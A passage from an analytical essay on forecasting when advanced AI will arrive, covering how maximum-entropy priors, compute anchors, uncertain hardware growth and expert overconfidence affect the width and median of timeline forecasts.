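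Entropy also depends on how the forecaster divides up the possibilities. In general, as davidad shows, she has to define it relative to a base measure, a rule for how much weight each region gets before she considers any evidence. With no other constraint, the maximum-entropy distribution is the base measure, if that can serve as a probability distribution. Maximum entropy is therefore a good standard of ignorance only if the base measure was already a good prior.

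Humbali's measure of entropy gives every year equal weight. If it gave equal weight to every doubling of the waiting time instead, the forecasts with medians of 30 and 50,000 years would have the same entropy, because they have the same shape on a logarithmic scale. The difference he took as a sign of humility therefore depends on his choice of measure.

The choice of scale matters even more for required compute. If a forecaster knew only that the requirement was between 10^23 and 10^43 FLOP, she could maximise entropy over the exponent and get a median of 10^33. If she maximised it over the raw number of operations, her median would be 5 × 10^42. She would then be 99% sure that the requirement was within two orders of magnitude of the top of the range, even though both distributions are as spread out as possible on their own scales.

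Faced with the counterexample, Humbali says that a forecast with a median of 30 years, spread over the next century, is about as uncertain as anyone could realistically be. In davidad's analysis, Humbali is now using his own prior as the base measure and asking everyone else to move towards it. Several commenters on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* gave the more general answer that doubt about an argument should return a forecaster to what she believed before she heard it. If everyone had previously expected AGI within five years, doubt about an argument for a later date would make their forecasts earlier.

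Humbali's two arguments also contradict each other. In the 2006 scene he says doubt doesn't move the median, and in the 2020 scene he says it moves the median later. Each can be right with a suitable prior, but he presents both as rules that need no prior.

### The case for keeping compute in the forecast

A forecaster who rejects the biological figure still needs something to use in its place. Christiano, in a comment on the dialogue, complained that Yudkowsky never named the alternative. He argued that nobody can show that a method doesn't work historically without comparing it to another, and he thought forecasts like Moravec's had done relatively well. Oliver Habryka replied that a critic can show that a method is unsound without supplying a full replacement. Christiano accepted this but still thought "the trick that never works" was an overstatement without evidence about the track record.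 Habryka's point is enough to justify distrusting 10^43, but a forecaster deciding how much weight to give that figure needs the comparison Christiano asked for.

Karnofsky makes that comparison for Moravec, who forecast in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive between 2010 and 2020. Those dates have passed, but Karnofsky judges the forecast against the available alternatives, mainly the common feeling that human-level AI was too remote to think about. Karnofsky's own median was around 2060, and given that, he found the forecast impressive for a technology with no roadmap. He thought that if AGI arrived between 2025 and 2040, the forecast would look extremely good and would be some evidence that the reasoning behind it was sound. This is a fair defence of using compute, though one forecast can't show whether Moravec had a good method or made a lucky error.

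Shulman gives a more direct reason to keep compute in the forecast. He models AI progress as the product of compute, human research effort and time. Compute has grown by many orders of magnitude and research labour by only a few, so he thinks hardware accounts for more of the progress and that forecasters should use all three inputs but give compute "pride of place". Moravec (1998) had similarly observed in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that AI performance tends to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster machines.

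Vanessa Kosoy objected that constant labour doesn't mean constant algorithms. Labour sets the speed at which algorithms improve, so a research community of fixed size keeps making discoveries, and knowledge can grow enormously while labour grows only a little. She also doubted that older methods could match newer ones with any reasonable amount of extra compute, and asked whether a 1960s-style chatbot could compete with GPT-3 at any scale.

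Shulman conceded that if compute and labour always rose together, nobody could tell from their history which had mattered more. But he pointed to other evidence, such as tests of old software on new hardware and what happened to progress when chip speeds began to improve more slowly. He thought this evidence tended to show that hardware accounted for more of the improvement, especially since some software advances happen only because researchers have more compute to experiment with.

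Mark Xu suggested how both could be right. Each algorithm improves with more compute up to some limit, after which extra compute helps little. New algorithms mainly raise that limit, so performance can keep growing with hardware. On this account, a 1960s chatbot would fail at any scale, yet compute would still have driven most of the progress. Kosoy replied that this could justify biological anchors as upper bounds, but she didn't see how it justified Cotra's neural-network anchors, since current algorithms might reach their limit well short of human ability.

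MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* also treats hardware as one of several necessary inputs, alongside better ideas, more data and more money. These grew unevenly, so some held AI back more than others. If a scarce input can hold back progress on its own, the fastest-growing input is not always the best guide to progress.

Shulman's argument is a good reason to measure progress in compute, but it doesn't establish how much compute is enough. The 20-watt comparison is weaker than Yudkowsky suggests, because compute has been a much better predictor than power of what AI can do. The choice of 10^43 as the centre still needs a separate defence.

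Alexander combines Shulman's argument with Christiano's table comparing natural and human designs. Nature usually outperforms engineers by a few orders of magnitude, though the estimates in the table span five. Alexander therefore thinks biology is some guide to required compute, and says the amount he updated on reading Cotra was not "literally zero". He doesn't work out how much he updated, because her median was close to what he already believed.

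*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* is more critical but reaches a similar conclusion. It praises the report and accepts that it is evidence against forecasts of AI centuries away, but doubts that it should reduce anyone's uncertainty by much. Cotra's distribution for required compute already runs from about 10^24 to 10^50 FLOP, and she converts it into dates using single guesses for the trends in prices, algorithms and spending. Before 2020, the critic expected AI in roughly 10 to 100 years, and still did after reading the report.

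The formula for combining an estimate with a prior gives a similar result. If Cotra's distribution is roughly a bell curve centred on 34.5 with a standard deviation of 6.7, someone with a prior of 30 ± 5 should move to 31.6 ± 4.0. Their forecast still comes mostly from their prior.

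## What a wider compute interval does to a forecast of dates

A forecaster usually estimates required compute because she wants a date, and widening her interval for compute can change her forecast of dates a great deal even if the median stays put. Suppose her median requirement is eight orders of magnitude above the compute developers can afford now. If supply grows by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, it will reach her median in 16 years. (Effective compute has recently grown about twice as fast, but 0.5 keeps the arithmetic simple.)

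Suppose also that her distribution for the requirement is a bell curve with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. Supply will grow by four orders in eight years, so AI arrives by then only if the requirement is at least four orders below her median. That is two standard deviations, so the chance is 2.3%. If she comes to doubt her method and widens the standard deviation to four orders, the same gap is only one standard deviation, and the chance rises to 15.9%. The chance that AI arrives within 24 years falls from 97.7% to 84.1%. The median date is 16 years away in both forecasts.

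The nearest dates change most in proportion. The chance of arrival within four years rises from 0.1% to 6.7%, about fifty times as high.

### When supply slows down

With steady growth, every order of magnitude takes two years, so an interval that is symmetric in compute is also symmetric in dates. If growth slows, the interval in dates can become asymmetric. Suppose growth falls to 0.1 orders a year after year 16, when supply reaches the forecaster's median requirement. If the requirement is four orders below the median, AI still arrives in year 8, 8 years before the median date. If it is four orders above, supply takes another 40 years to reach it, and AI arrives in year 56.

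Her median stays at 16 years, because a higher requirement still means a later date and half her probability remains on each side. Her mean was also 16 years under steady growth, however wide her interval, but the slowdown raises it to about 22 years for the narrow forecast and 29 for the wide one.

| | Steady growth, standard deviation 2 | Steady growth, standard deviation 4 | Slowing growth, standard deviation 2 | Slowing growth, standard deviation 4 |
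|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance within 8 years | 2.3% | 15.9% | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| Chance within 24 years | 97.7% | 84.1% | 65.5% | 57.9% |
| Median wait (years) | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Mean wait (years) | 16 | 16 | 22 | 29 |
| 90% interval (years) | 9–23 | 3–29 | 9–49 | 3–82 |

The same effect appears in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts when AI will reach milestones such as the full automation of coding. A reader asked whether another year of data would reduce the uncertainty. AI Futures Project replied that it should on average, but that evidence for later dates might increase it. Compute and human labour grow more slowly further into the future, so the same uncertainty spans more years.

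A slowdown of roughly this size is a serious possibility for hardware. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* expects annual growth in global AI compute, which has already slowed from 3.4-fold to about 2.2-fold, to fall to 1.25-fold by 2031. These rates equal 0.53, 0.34 and 0.10 orders of magnitude a year. The main cause it gives is a shortage of the lithography machines that print advanced chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points to the years it takes to build the largest data centres, such as Meta's Hyperion site, which has a lead time of four to five years.

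There is also evidence against an early slowdown. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year. But the record can keep rising while growth in total capacity slows, if companies put more of their chips in one place.

Better software could also make up for slower growth in hardware. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that algorithms improve by about 3.5-fold a year, or 0.54 orders of magnitude. If that continued, effective compute would still grow by more than 0.6 orders of magnitude a year after hardware growth fell to 1.25-fold. Growth in effective compute would fall to 0.1 orders of magnitude a year only if software progress nearly stopped as well. Software progress might slow considerably, since researchers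 need compute to test their ideas.

Growth could also speed up, especially if AI systems take over more of the research. If it rose to two orders of magnitude a year after year 16, a requirement four orders above the median would delay AI by only two years, to year 18. A requirement four orders below the median would still bring it forward by eight years, so widening the interval would make the mean date earlier. A forecaster therefore needs to consider future growth before she can say in which direction a wider compute interval will stretch her range of dates.

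### When growth itself is uncertain

So far the forecaster has known how fast supply will grow. Suppose she now thinks it will grow by either 0.4 or 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, with equal probability. If AI requires exactly eight orders of magnitude more compute than the present supply, it arrives in 20 years at the slower rate and in 13.3 at the faster one. Compared with the 16 years it would take at the average rate of 0.5, the slower rate adds 4 years and the faster one saves only 2.7, because the wait is the gap divided by the growth rate.

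D'Agostini's *Asymmetric Uncertainties* gives a rule for estimating the mean after this kind of non-linear conversion. The forecaster moves the input one standard deviation each way, measures how far the output moves each time, and adds half the difference to the central answer. Here the two movements differ by 1.3 years, so the mean wait rises to about 16.7 years.

The median wait can stay at 16 years even if the growth rate and the compute requirement are both uncertain. AI arrives after year 16 if the requirement exceeds 16 years of growth. If the distributions for growth and the requirement are independent and symmetric, and growth is always positive, the requirement is equally likely to be above or below that amount.

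Lopsided uncertainty about growth moves the median. D'Agostini gives the example of a quantity that must lie between −1 and 1 and is most likely to be 0.5. It has more room to fall below 0.5 than to rise above it, so its mean is only 0.17. Adding the most likely values of two such quantities gives 1.00, but their sum has a mean of 0.34 and a most likely value of 0.45. For ten such quantities, the same method gives 5.00, when the mean of the sum is 1.70.

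A forecaster can make the same mistake by building a date from the most likely value of each input. Suppose she gives a 50% chance that growth stays at 0.5 orders a year, 40% that it averages 0.25 and 10% that it averages 0.75. The most likely rate gives a wait of 16 years, but her median wait should be about 19. The median is about the same whether the standard deviation for required compute is two or four orders, so the shift comes from her doubts about growth, and leaving the compute median unchanged would not prevent it.

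### Ruling out compute that developers have already tried

In the example, a standard deviation of four leaves a 2.3% chance that human-level AI needs less compute than developers can already afford. A standard deviation of eight raises that chance to 15.9%. If developers have tried that much compute without success, the forecaster should move this probability to higher requirements, as Cotra did when she updated against low values.

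Suppose the forecaster rules out every requirement below present supply and scales up the remaining probabilities to total one. With a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, almost nothing changes. With four, her median requirement rises by 0.1 orders, which delays the median date by about three months. With eight, it rises by 1.6 orders, and the median wait goes from 16 years to 19.2. If growth in supply also falls to 0.1 orders a year after year 16, those 1.6 orders take another 16 years, and the median wait doubles to 32.

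The wider a forecaster's original interval, the more probability she placed on compute requirements that the record of past attempts rules out. Because that record rules out only low requirements, widening the interval equally in both directions raises her median once she takes the record into account.

Excluding the low requirements also limits how much probability widening can add to early dates. With those excluded, the chance of arrival within eight years is 13.9% at a standard deviation of four, peaks at about 18% at around seven, and falls to 13.4% at sixteen. Beyond the peak, further widening mostly adds probability to requirements that developers will not reach for decades.

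As the supply of compute grows, developers test more of the range. If eight years pass without human-level AI, a forecaster who began with a standard deviation of four should move her median from year 16 to about year 17.6, while one who began with two should move it by only about a month. The first forecaster could foresee this delay if nothing happened, but that does not violate conservation of expected evidence, because she also gave a 16% chance that AI would arrive in those eight years, which would have moved her estimate earlier.

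A sharp cut-off at present supply is a simplification, though. Developers have tried that amount of compute only with the methods, data and training tasks they had, and a better method might succeed with the same amount. Measuring in effective compute addresses some of this problem, but the position of the cut-off then depends on an estimate of how much software has improved. AI Futures Project uses effective compute in its model, but its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) calls the idea that a single number for training compute determines capability "increasingly fraught".

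Softening the cut-off at present supply can make its effect on the median smaller or larger. If the forecaster thinks past failures are weak evidence, she might halve the probability of requirements below present supply instead of removing it. With a standard deviation of eight orders of magnitude, her median then rises by 0.8 orders instead of 1.6. But she might instead think that a requirement only slightly above present supply would already have produced signs of success. If she removes everything below present supply and also halves the probability of the next four orders, her median rises by 2.4 orders.

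### Unknown errors in a model of dates

Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues on the *AI Futures Model* disagreed about how to handle errors they could not identify. Kokotajlo kept the model's median and spread his probability in both directions, as Humbali does, but over dates instead of compute. In December 2025 he gave a 9% chance of dramatic change by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050.

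His colleague Eli Lifland moved the median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because of unknown limitations and mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of data. He gave a 10% chance of arrival by mid-2027, 5 years before his median, and a 90% chance by 2085, more than 52 years after it.

Lifland had made a similar adjustment to the team's previous model, which gave a median of December 2028 for an AI that surpassed human coders. He had said 2030, which he now considers closer to the truth. This is some evidence that unknown errors in such models make the dates too early. The team had since found that the earlier model did not properly account for diminishing returns to software research, which would make its dates too early. But this is a single case, and the next revision moved the dates earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for fully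 automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount.

Another colleague, Brendan Halstead, thought the model was too confident in August 2026. He cut its chance of fully automated coding by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. Those two changes alone don't show whether he moved the median, because both dates come after the model's median and widening the distribution around it would also have lowered both probabilities. But he said that "unknown unknowns" should make the median later.

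Lifland and Halstead could be right about dates even if Humbali is right about compute, because a model can omit an obstacle, such as a shortage of data, that delays AI without raising the compute it needs. But a model can also omit shortcuts, so a forecaster who moves the median later has to judge that the missing obstacles outweigh the missing shortcuts.

### Why early dates can matter more than the median

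Suppose the forecaster is considering an emergency plan that helps only if AI arrives within eight years. Under the narrow forecast, the chance of that is 2.3%, so the plan is worthwhile only if its benefit in that case would be at least 44 times its cost. Under the wide forecast, 6.3 times is enough. A plan that was clearly not worthwhile may therefore become worthwhile, even though her median date is the same.

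Widening raises the chance of a wait of more than 24 years by as much, but that usually affects her present choices less. If AI has not arrived in eight years, she can start many of the preparations for a late arrival then. She can't postpone preparing for an early arrival in the same way. The main exceptions are projects that take decades to produce results, which she has to start early even if she expects to need them late.

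A median also doesn't measure how much a plan depends on one particular date. In the narrow forecast, AI has a 95% chance of arriving between years 8 and 24, so preparing only for that period carries a small risk. In the wide forecast the chance is 68%, so the same plan has almost a one in three chance of missing the date when AI arrives.

### Ord's case for broad timelines

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* (2026) that most people should plan for a wide range of dates instead of trying to decide between early and late ones. One of his reasons is that well-informed experts disagree so much that a narrow forecast would mean dismissing many people who are just as likely to be right. The other is that the experts' own distributions are wide, including those of people known for predicting that AI will come soon.

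Ord's main example is Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that can match or beat the best human experts in almost every kind of intellectual work. The most likely year is 2028, but there is only a 27% chance that it will happen by then. The median is 2030, and the 80% interval runs from 2027 to after 2050. Ord converts this into American presidential terms and gets a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later still. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of planning for the wrong one.

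Ord also compares 2023 forecasts by Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, of when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were very different, but the distributions had similar shapes and overlapped a lot. Since then, Kokotajlo's median has moved later and Erdil's earlier. In surveys of AI researchers from 2022 and 2023, the combined forecasts had 80% intervals that ran from years to centuries. These forecasts concern different milestones, so some of the spread between them comes from differing definitions rather than disagreement about the future.

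Ord forecasts when there will be AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, which was 12 years away in 2026, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. The interval therefore extends 9 years before the median and 88 years after it. The later side would still be longer if waiting time were measured on a logarithmic scale.

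Toby Ord wants governments to do more to prepare for transformative AI arriving early. But he thinks people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting projects that take longer. A book, for instance, takes about five years to have much influence. Since he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, a book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Founding a research field or an organisation may also be worthwhile, because such projects can grow for decades. In a later interview with Rob Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord said individuals need not prepare for every plausible date themselves, so long as somebody is preparing for each one.

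### Greenblatt's reply

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that he agreed with much of this but that most people should still focus on early dates. He thinks work aimed at early dates has more effect because fewer people are doing it, the risks are greater, and the world will have changed less, which makes it easier to choose an approach that fits. He expects much of this work to remain useful if AI comes late, while work designed for a late arrival is less likely to help if AI comes early.

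Greenblatt also gives early dates a higher probability than Ord does. He puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. He says that deferring to other experts makes his distribution a bit wider and its median correspondingly later. The median moves later because those experts expect AI later than he does.

The disagreement depends on both the probability of an early arrival and how much more good the same work would do in that case. In the wide forecast from the example, AI is 5.3 times as likely to arrive after year 8 as before it, so early dates matter as much as all later ones combined if work does 5.3 times as much good when AI comes early. With the narrow forecast, it would need to do 43 times as much. With Ord's one in five chance for the next five years, four times is enough, and with Greenblatt's 50%, the two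 periods matter equally even if work does no more good when AI comes early. However, full automation of AI research may come well before Ord's transformative AI, so Ord and Greenblatt may disagree less about timing than these figures suggest.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) questions whether early dates have such a large advantage. It accepts that takeover risk is probably higher if AI comes soon and that fewer people are working on that case, but a longer wait gives people more time to raise money, train researchers and learn more. It concludes that work to prevent an AI takeover is probably most valuable if AI automates its own research in 2 to 10 years, with the earlier part of that period better for hands-on work and the later part better for funding. For work on improving the future if humans avoid a takeover, it favours dates more than 10 years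 away.

Two contributors, Mia and Will, also estimated how good the future would be if humans avoided an AI takeover. They put its value about 30–50% higher if AI automated its own research by 2035 than if it did so by 2027. A person would therefore have to reduce the risk of takeover by 30–50% more in the early case to do as much good. They say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have reversed the result. Their figures are a reason not to assume that early dates have a large advantage for every kind of work, though they don't refute Greenblatt.

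### The safe uncertainty fallacy

A wide interval is not a reason to stop worrying, though some people treat it as one. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander gives the name "safe uncertainty fallacy" to the argument that because nobody can predict what will happen, everything will be fine. He says people argued this way about AI timelines for years, treating their ignorance of the date as a reason to think it was far off. In the example, a forecaster who made this mistake would relax because she had no idea when AI would arrive, even though the chance of arrival within eight years had just risen sevenfold.

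Alexander was responding to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody can foresee the effects of a technology as radical as AI. Cowen compared AI to fire and the printing press, called existential risk from AI a "distant possibility, just like every other future", and thought society should press ahead. Alexander could not find a strong version of the argument, so he considered three possible versions.

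One version is that new technologies have almost never threatened humanity, so AI probably won't either. Alexander replies that the answer depends on what AI is compared to. None of a hundred or so major inventions has wiped out humanity, but when a more intelligent human species has appeared, it has replaced its predecessor. Another version is that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes and so has a 1% chance. Alexander imagines an alien starship approaching Earth and points out that listing more harmless reasons for its visit would not make an attack less likely. The last version is that anything unproven has no chance of happening. He rejects this because a lack of evidence for a danger is not evidence of safety.

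Alexander adds that someone with total uncertainty about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. This doesn't work as a general rule for dates. A forecaster who knew nothing would have to give 50% to arrival within 8 years and 50% to arrival within 24, which leaves no chance of arrival in between. The rule, like Humbali's appeal to maximum entropy, depends on how the forecaster divides up the possibilities. Alexander doesn't use it for his own estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI, which he put at 33% after thinking about it at length.

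Cowen also made a point that none of the three versions covers. He argued that disaster is easier to describe than the many ways society might adapt, so people who think about AI for a long time become too pessimistic. If he is right, the error has a direction, and that is a reason to lower the estimated risk. But he would need evidence that the bias exists and some idea of its size, and the unpredictability of the future provides neither.

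Ord warns officials against a milder form of the fallacy. A minister who hears that experts don't know when AI will arrive might feel free to assume whichever credible date is most convenient. Ord compares the situation to that of a town near a volcano that might erupt within a year or not for a decade or more. The town needs an evacuation plan now, because it could not finish any defences within a year, but it should also start building earthworks to divert the lava in case it has longer.

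## How wide intervals need to be

A forecaster who widens her interval around 10^43 FLOP has to decide how far. In the earlier example she gave the unknown offset a standard deviation, t, of four orders of magnitude, but only as an illustration. She can't get a better value from the estimate itself, but she can look at how badly experts in other fields have misjudged their own errors.

Physicists have one of the longest records of published estimates with error bars. In a 1986 study, reprinted as *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (2012), Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared old published values of physical constants with modern ones. Physicists had intended the error bars on their recommended values to cover every source of uncertainty. Yet for about 25 years in the early twentieth century, the error bar on the recommended speed of light did not reach today's value, according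 to *Cognitive Challenges in Estimating Uncertainty* (2008), a draft from the US Climate Change Science Program that describes the study's findings. The same happened with other constants, including Planck's constant and the charge of the electron.

Those error bars were one standard deviation long, so the true value should have fallen outside them about a third of the time, and a single miss would mean little. But successive measurements shared an error. Those made between 1935 and 1941 converged on a speed of light 17 kilometres per second too low, and their agreement made the result look more secure than it was.

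### How often expert intervals miss

Overprecision is being too sure that one's answers are accurate. In the laboratory studies that CCSP summarises, people gave probability distributions for known quantities, such as the distance between two places. The middle half of these distributions should have contained the truth half the time, but typically did so only 20–40% of the time. The truth should have fallen outside the 98% intervals 2% of the time, but the actual figure ranged from 5% to 50%.

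Experts' intervals contain the truth more often than laypeople's, but still less often than they should. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* reports 75% intervals for four outcomes from 93 experts and 1,459 laypeople. On average, three of each person's four intervals should have contained the truth. The actual average was 1.82 for experts and 0.49 for laypeople. All four outcomes belonged to the same pandemic, so one misjudgement about its course could have made several of an expert's intervals miss.

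Liberty Street Economics' *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024) examined professional economists' forecasts of American growth and inflation from 1982 to 2022, comparing the squared error of each forecast with the variance the forecaster had stated. For forecasts one to two years ahead, the squared errors were two to four times the stated variance, so the intervals should have been 1.4 to 2 times as wide. For forecasts less than a year ahead, the intervals were if anything too wide. The evidence of overconfidence is clear only for growth at the longest horizons, because the inflation results are also consistent with good calibration.

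The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) describes another study of the same survey. The study covered 16,559 forecasts made since 1968, in which economists were 53% confident on average and right 23% of the time. These averages can hide a difference between short and long horizons, and forecasts of required compute are nearer the long end.

*Overconfidence in Probability Distributions* (Soll, Palley and colleagues, 2023) explains overconfidence in a way that closely matches the distinction between scatter and offset. The researchers asked 594 people about everyday quantities, such as the income of a household picked at random from a certain American city. A well-calibrated answer has to allow both for the variation in incomes within the city (scatter) and for the possibility that the person answering is wrong about the typical income there (offset). On average, people's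 confidence was about ten percentage points higher than their accuracy.

The researchers told some participants the true median for each city. Those who didn't know it should have given wider distributions, because theirs could be centred in the wrong place. But the two groups' distributions were almost equally concentrated, scoring 0.437 without the median and 0.433 with it on a scale from 0 to 1. People who knew the median were better calibrated only because they were more accurate. The participants had a fairly good idea of how much the quantities varied (the forecaster's s), but they added almost nothing for the chance that their distributions were centred in the wrong place (t).

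Humbali's advice to widen the interval corrects a mistake people do make, which is to set intervals too narrow, but the advice is hard to follow. Soll and colleagues recall that two earlier researchers, Alpert and Raiffa, begged their subjects, "For heaven's sake, Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!" According to APS's *People Are Overly Confident in Their Own Knowledge, Despite Errors*, feedback on past errors cured overprecision in Mannes and Moore's experiments only when the experimenters exaggerated the errors by a factor of 2.5.

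A forecaster might instead ask a language model for the interval. Moore (2026), in *Overconfidence in people and LLMs*, designed a test that compares people with language models and counts a distribution as overprecise if it is narrower than the true one. That standard is too lenient for the forecaster. The people in Soll's experiment would have barely failed it, because their distributions were nearly as wide as the true ones. A model could pass and its intervals could still miss the true value far too often if its distributions were in the wrong place.

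### Why extreme errors are common

The largest comparison of scientific measurements suggests that the main problem is how often very large errors occur. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, nuclear and particle physics, and tests in which several laboratories measured the same thing. He compared the difference between each pair of measurements of the same quantity with the pair's combined stated uncertainty. If errors followed a bell curve, the difference would be more than five times the combined uncertainty in about six pairs in ten million. It was that large in 2.0% of pairs in medicine, 2.4% in particle physics, 3.3% in nuclear physics, and 12% in the comparisons between laboratories.

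Most researchers had judged the typical size of their errors fairly well but hadn't allowed for the occasional enormous one. In 1996, Germany's national measurement institute published a value for Newton's gravitational constant that was 50 standard errors from the accepted one, and it took eight years to trace the fault to a wrong assumption about one component. Leaving out results from before 2000 hardly changed the tails in most fields, so old, careless experiments weren't to blame.

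Bailey suggests that the tails are heavy because researchers find their mistakes by checking whether results agree, and truly independent checks are scarce. A check is more likely to expose a larger error, but with only a few checks, some large errors go undetected.

A forecast also gets heavy tails when the forecaster is unsure how large the offset might be. Suppose she thinks her total error has a standard deviation of either two or six orders of magnitude, with equal probability. The average variance is (4 + 36)/2 = 20, so her overall standard deviation is 4.47, the same as in the widened forecast. A single bell curve with that standard deviation gives a 0.7% chance that the truth is more than 12 orders of magnitude from the estimate, while an equal mixture of the two bell curves gives 2.3%. Beyond 18 orders, the mixture gives more than twenty times as much probability as the single curve.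 It also puts more probability close to the estimate and less at intermediate distances.

Her 90% interval hardly notices the difference, extending 7.7 orders each way instead of 7.4. Her 99% interval extends 14.0 instead of 11.5.

Particle physicists have a general version of this calculation, which they call the "error on the error". Cowan (2018), in *Statistical Models with Uncertain Error Parameters*, lets r stand for the relative uncertainty in a stated standard deviation. If a physicist thinks the stated figure could easily be off by half, r is 0.5. Under his assumptions, the error then follows not a bell curve but a Student t distribution, a similar curve with heavier tails. A number called the degrees of freedom, ν, sets how heavy they are:

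ν = 1 / (2r²)

As r approaches zero, ν grows without limit and the curve becomes normal. With r at 0.5, ν is 2, which is about what Bailey found for nuclear physics. Cowan thinks the stated size of an error in a theoretical calculation might reasonably be off by 50% or even a factor of two. The forecaster's value for t is surely at least that uncertain.

The table applies the formula to her total standard deviation of 4.47 orders of magnitude. Each multiplier is the number of standard deviations the interval extends in each direction.

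| Relative uncertainty, r | ν | 90% multiplier | 99% multiplier | 90% half-width (orders of magnitude) | 99% half-width (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (normal) | no limit | 1.64 | 2.58 | 7.4 | 11.5 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 1.86 | 3.36 | 8.3 | 15.0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.92 | 9.92 | 13.1 | 44.4 |
| 0.71 | 1 | 6.31 | 63.7 | 28.2 | 285 |

At r = 0.5, the 90% interval is 1.8 times as wide as the normal one, and the 99% interval is nearly four times as wide. The last row is for a physicist who has only two estimates and judges the error from the gap between them.

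Some of these intervals are too wide to take literally. A 99% interval that extends 44.4 orders of magnitude each way from 10^43 operations has a lower end below one operation. The forecaster has to cut it off using other evidence, such as how much compute developers have already tried. The heavy tails also strengthen the case for fixing the median rather than the mean, because the mean number of operations is infinite under a Student t distribution on the logarithmic scale.

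When several estimates are available, allowing for an error on the error can move the centre of the interval as well as widen it. In his lectures *Topics in statistical data analysis for high-energy physics* (2010), Cowan averages four measurements with equal stated errors, three near 1.0 and one much higher. If he treats the stated errors as exact, the average is 1.125 with an error of 0.07, the same error as when all four agree. If he assumes an error on the error of 50%, the average drops to 1.093 and its error rises to 0.09, because the outlier gets less weight and the disagreement between measurements adds uncertainty. *Correlated Systematic Uncertainties and Errors-on-Errors in Measurement Combinations* (2024) applies the same model to the mass of the top quark.

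### Setting the width from past errors

Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, proposed using the record of past errors to decide how much to widen new intervals. He paired early measurements in physics with much more precise later ones and expressed the difference in terms of the early measurement's stated standard error. The 1961 value for the mass of the electron, for instance, was 3.3 standard errors from the 1990 value. Between 15% and 30% of early values were off by more than two standard errors, compared with the 5% expected under a normal distribution. An interval had to extend about 3.8 standard errors each way, rather than 1.96, to contain the true value 95% of the time.

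Projections about society were worse. Shlyakhter examined the United Nations' 1973 population forecasts for 1985 and American energy forecasts for 1990. Energy forecasts made three years ahead had somewhat smaller errors than those made seven years ahead, but their ranges were also narrower, so the true values fell outside them about as often. His formula for these projections implies that a 95% interval should extend about 8.1 standard deviations each way. That figure depends on his assumption that the forecasters' "low" and "high" values, which had no stated probability, marked a 68% range. But he also left out every case more than ten standard deviations from the truth, which makes the record look better than it was.

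We can compare these records by how many times wider the intervals should have been. For the pandemic experts, calculating this factor requires assuming that their errors were normally distributed around zero. The last column shows the value of t that corresponds to each factor for a forecaster whose own scatter, s, is two orders of magnitude.

| Record | Source | Factor by which intervals were too narrow | Implied t (orders of magnitude) |
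|---|---|---|---|
| Economic forecasts, one to two years ahead | Liberty Street Economics | 1.4–2.0 | 2.0–3.5 |
| Experts on the pandemic | *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| Early measurements in physics | Shlyakhter | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| Seven fundamental constants | Bailey | 3.7 | 7.1 |
| Population and energy projections | Shlyakhter | 4.1 | 8.0 |

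The illustrative t of four orders of magnitude widened the forecaster's interval by a factor of 2.2, which is slightly more than the first three records imply and much less than the last two imply. The gravitational constant, which is notoriously hard to measure, accounts for much of the figure for fundamental constants. If she accepts the whole range of factors, her 90% interval should be between 9 and 27 orders of magnitude wide, depending mostly on which record she thinks her problem resembles.

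A forecaster who had past cases of the same kind could use conformal prediction, which doesn't require her to choose a probability curve for her errors. She would widen her interval until it would have covered a chosen share of past cases. Suppose she has 19 resolved estimates and wants a 90% interval. She lists how far each estimate was from the truth, ignoring direction, and extends her new interval by the 18th smallest of these errors on each side of her estimate. If the new case is of the same kind as the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the first 18. The method needs at least nine past cases for 90% coverage and at least 99 for 99% coverage.

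Like Humbali, this version extends both ends equally. The forecaster can also calibrate each end separately. Suppose that in her 19 past cases the truth ranged from nine orders of magnitude below the estimate to one order above it, and that the second-largest error was eight orders below. Extending both ends of her current estimate of 10^43 by eight orders gives 10^35 to 10^51. If she calibrates the ends separately, she uses the most extreme error on each side, because a new case has a 5% chance of falling below all the old ones and a 5% chance of falling above them. This gives 10^34 to 10^44. The second interval has the same nominal coverage but is six orders of magnitude narrower, and its midpoint on a log scale is 10^39 instead of 10^43.

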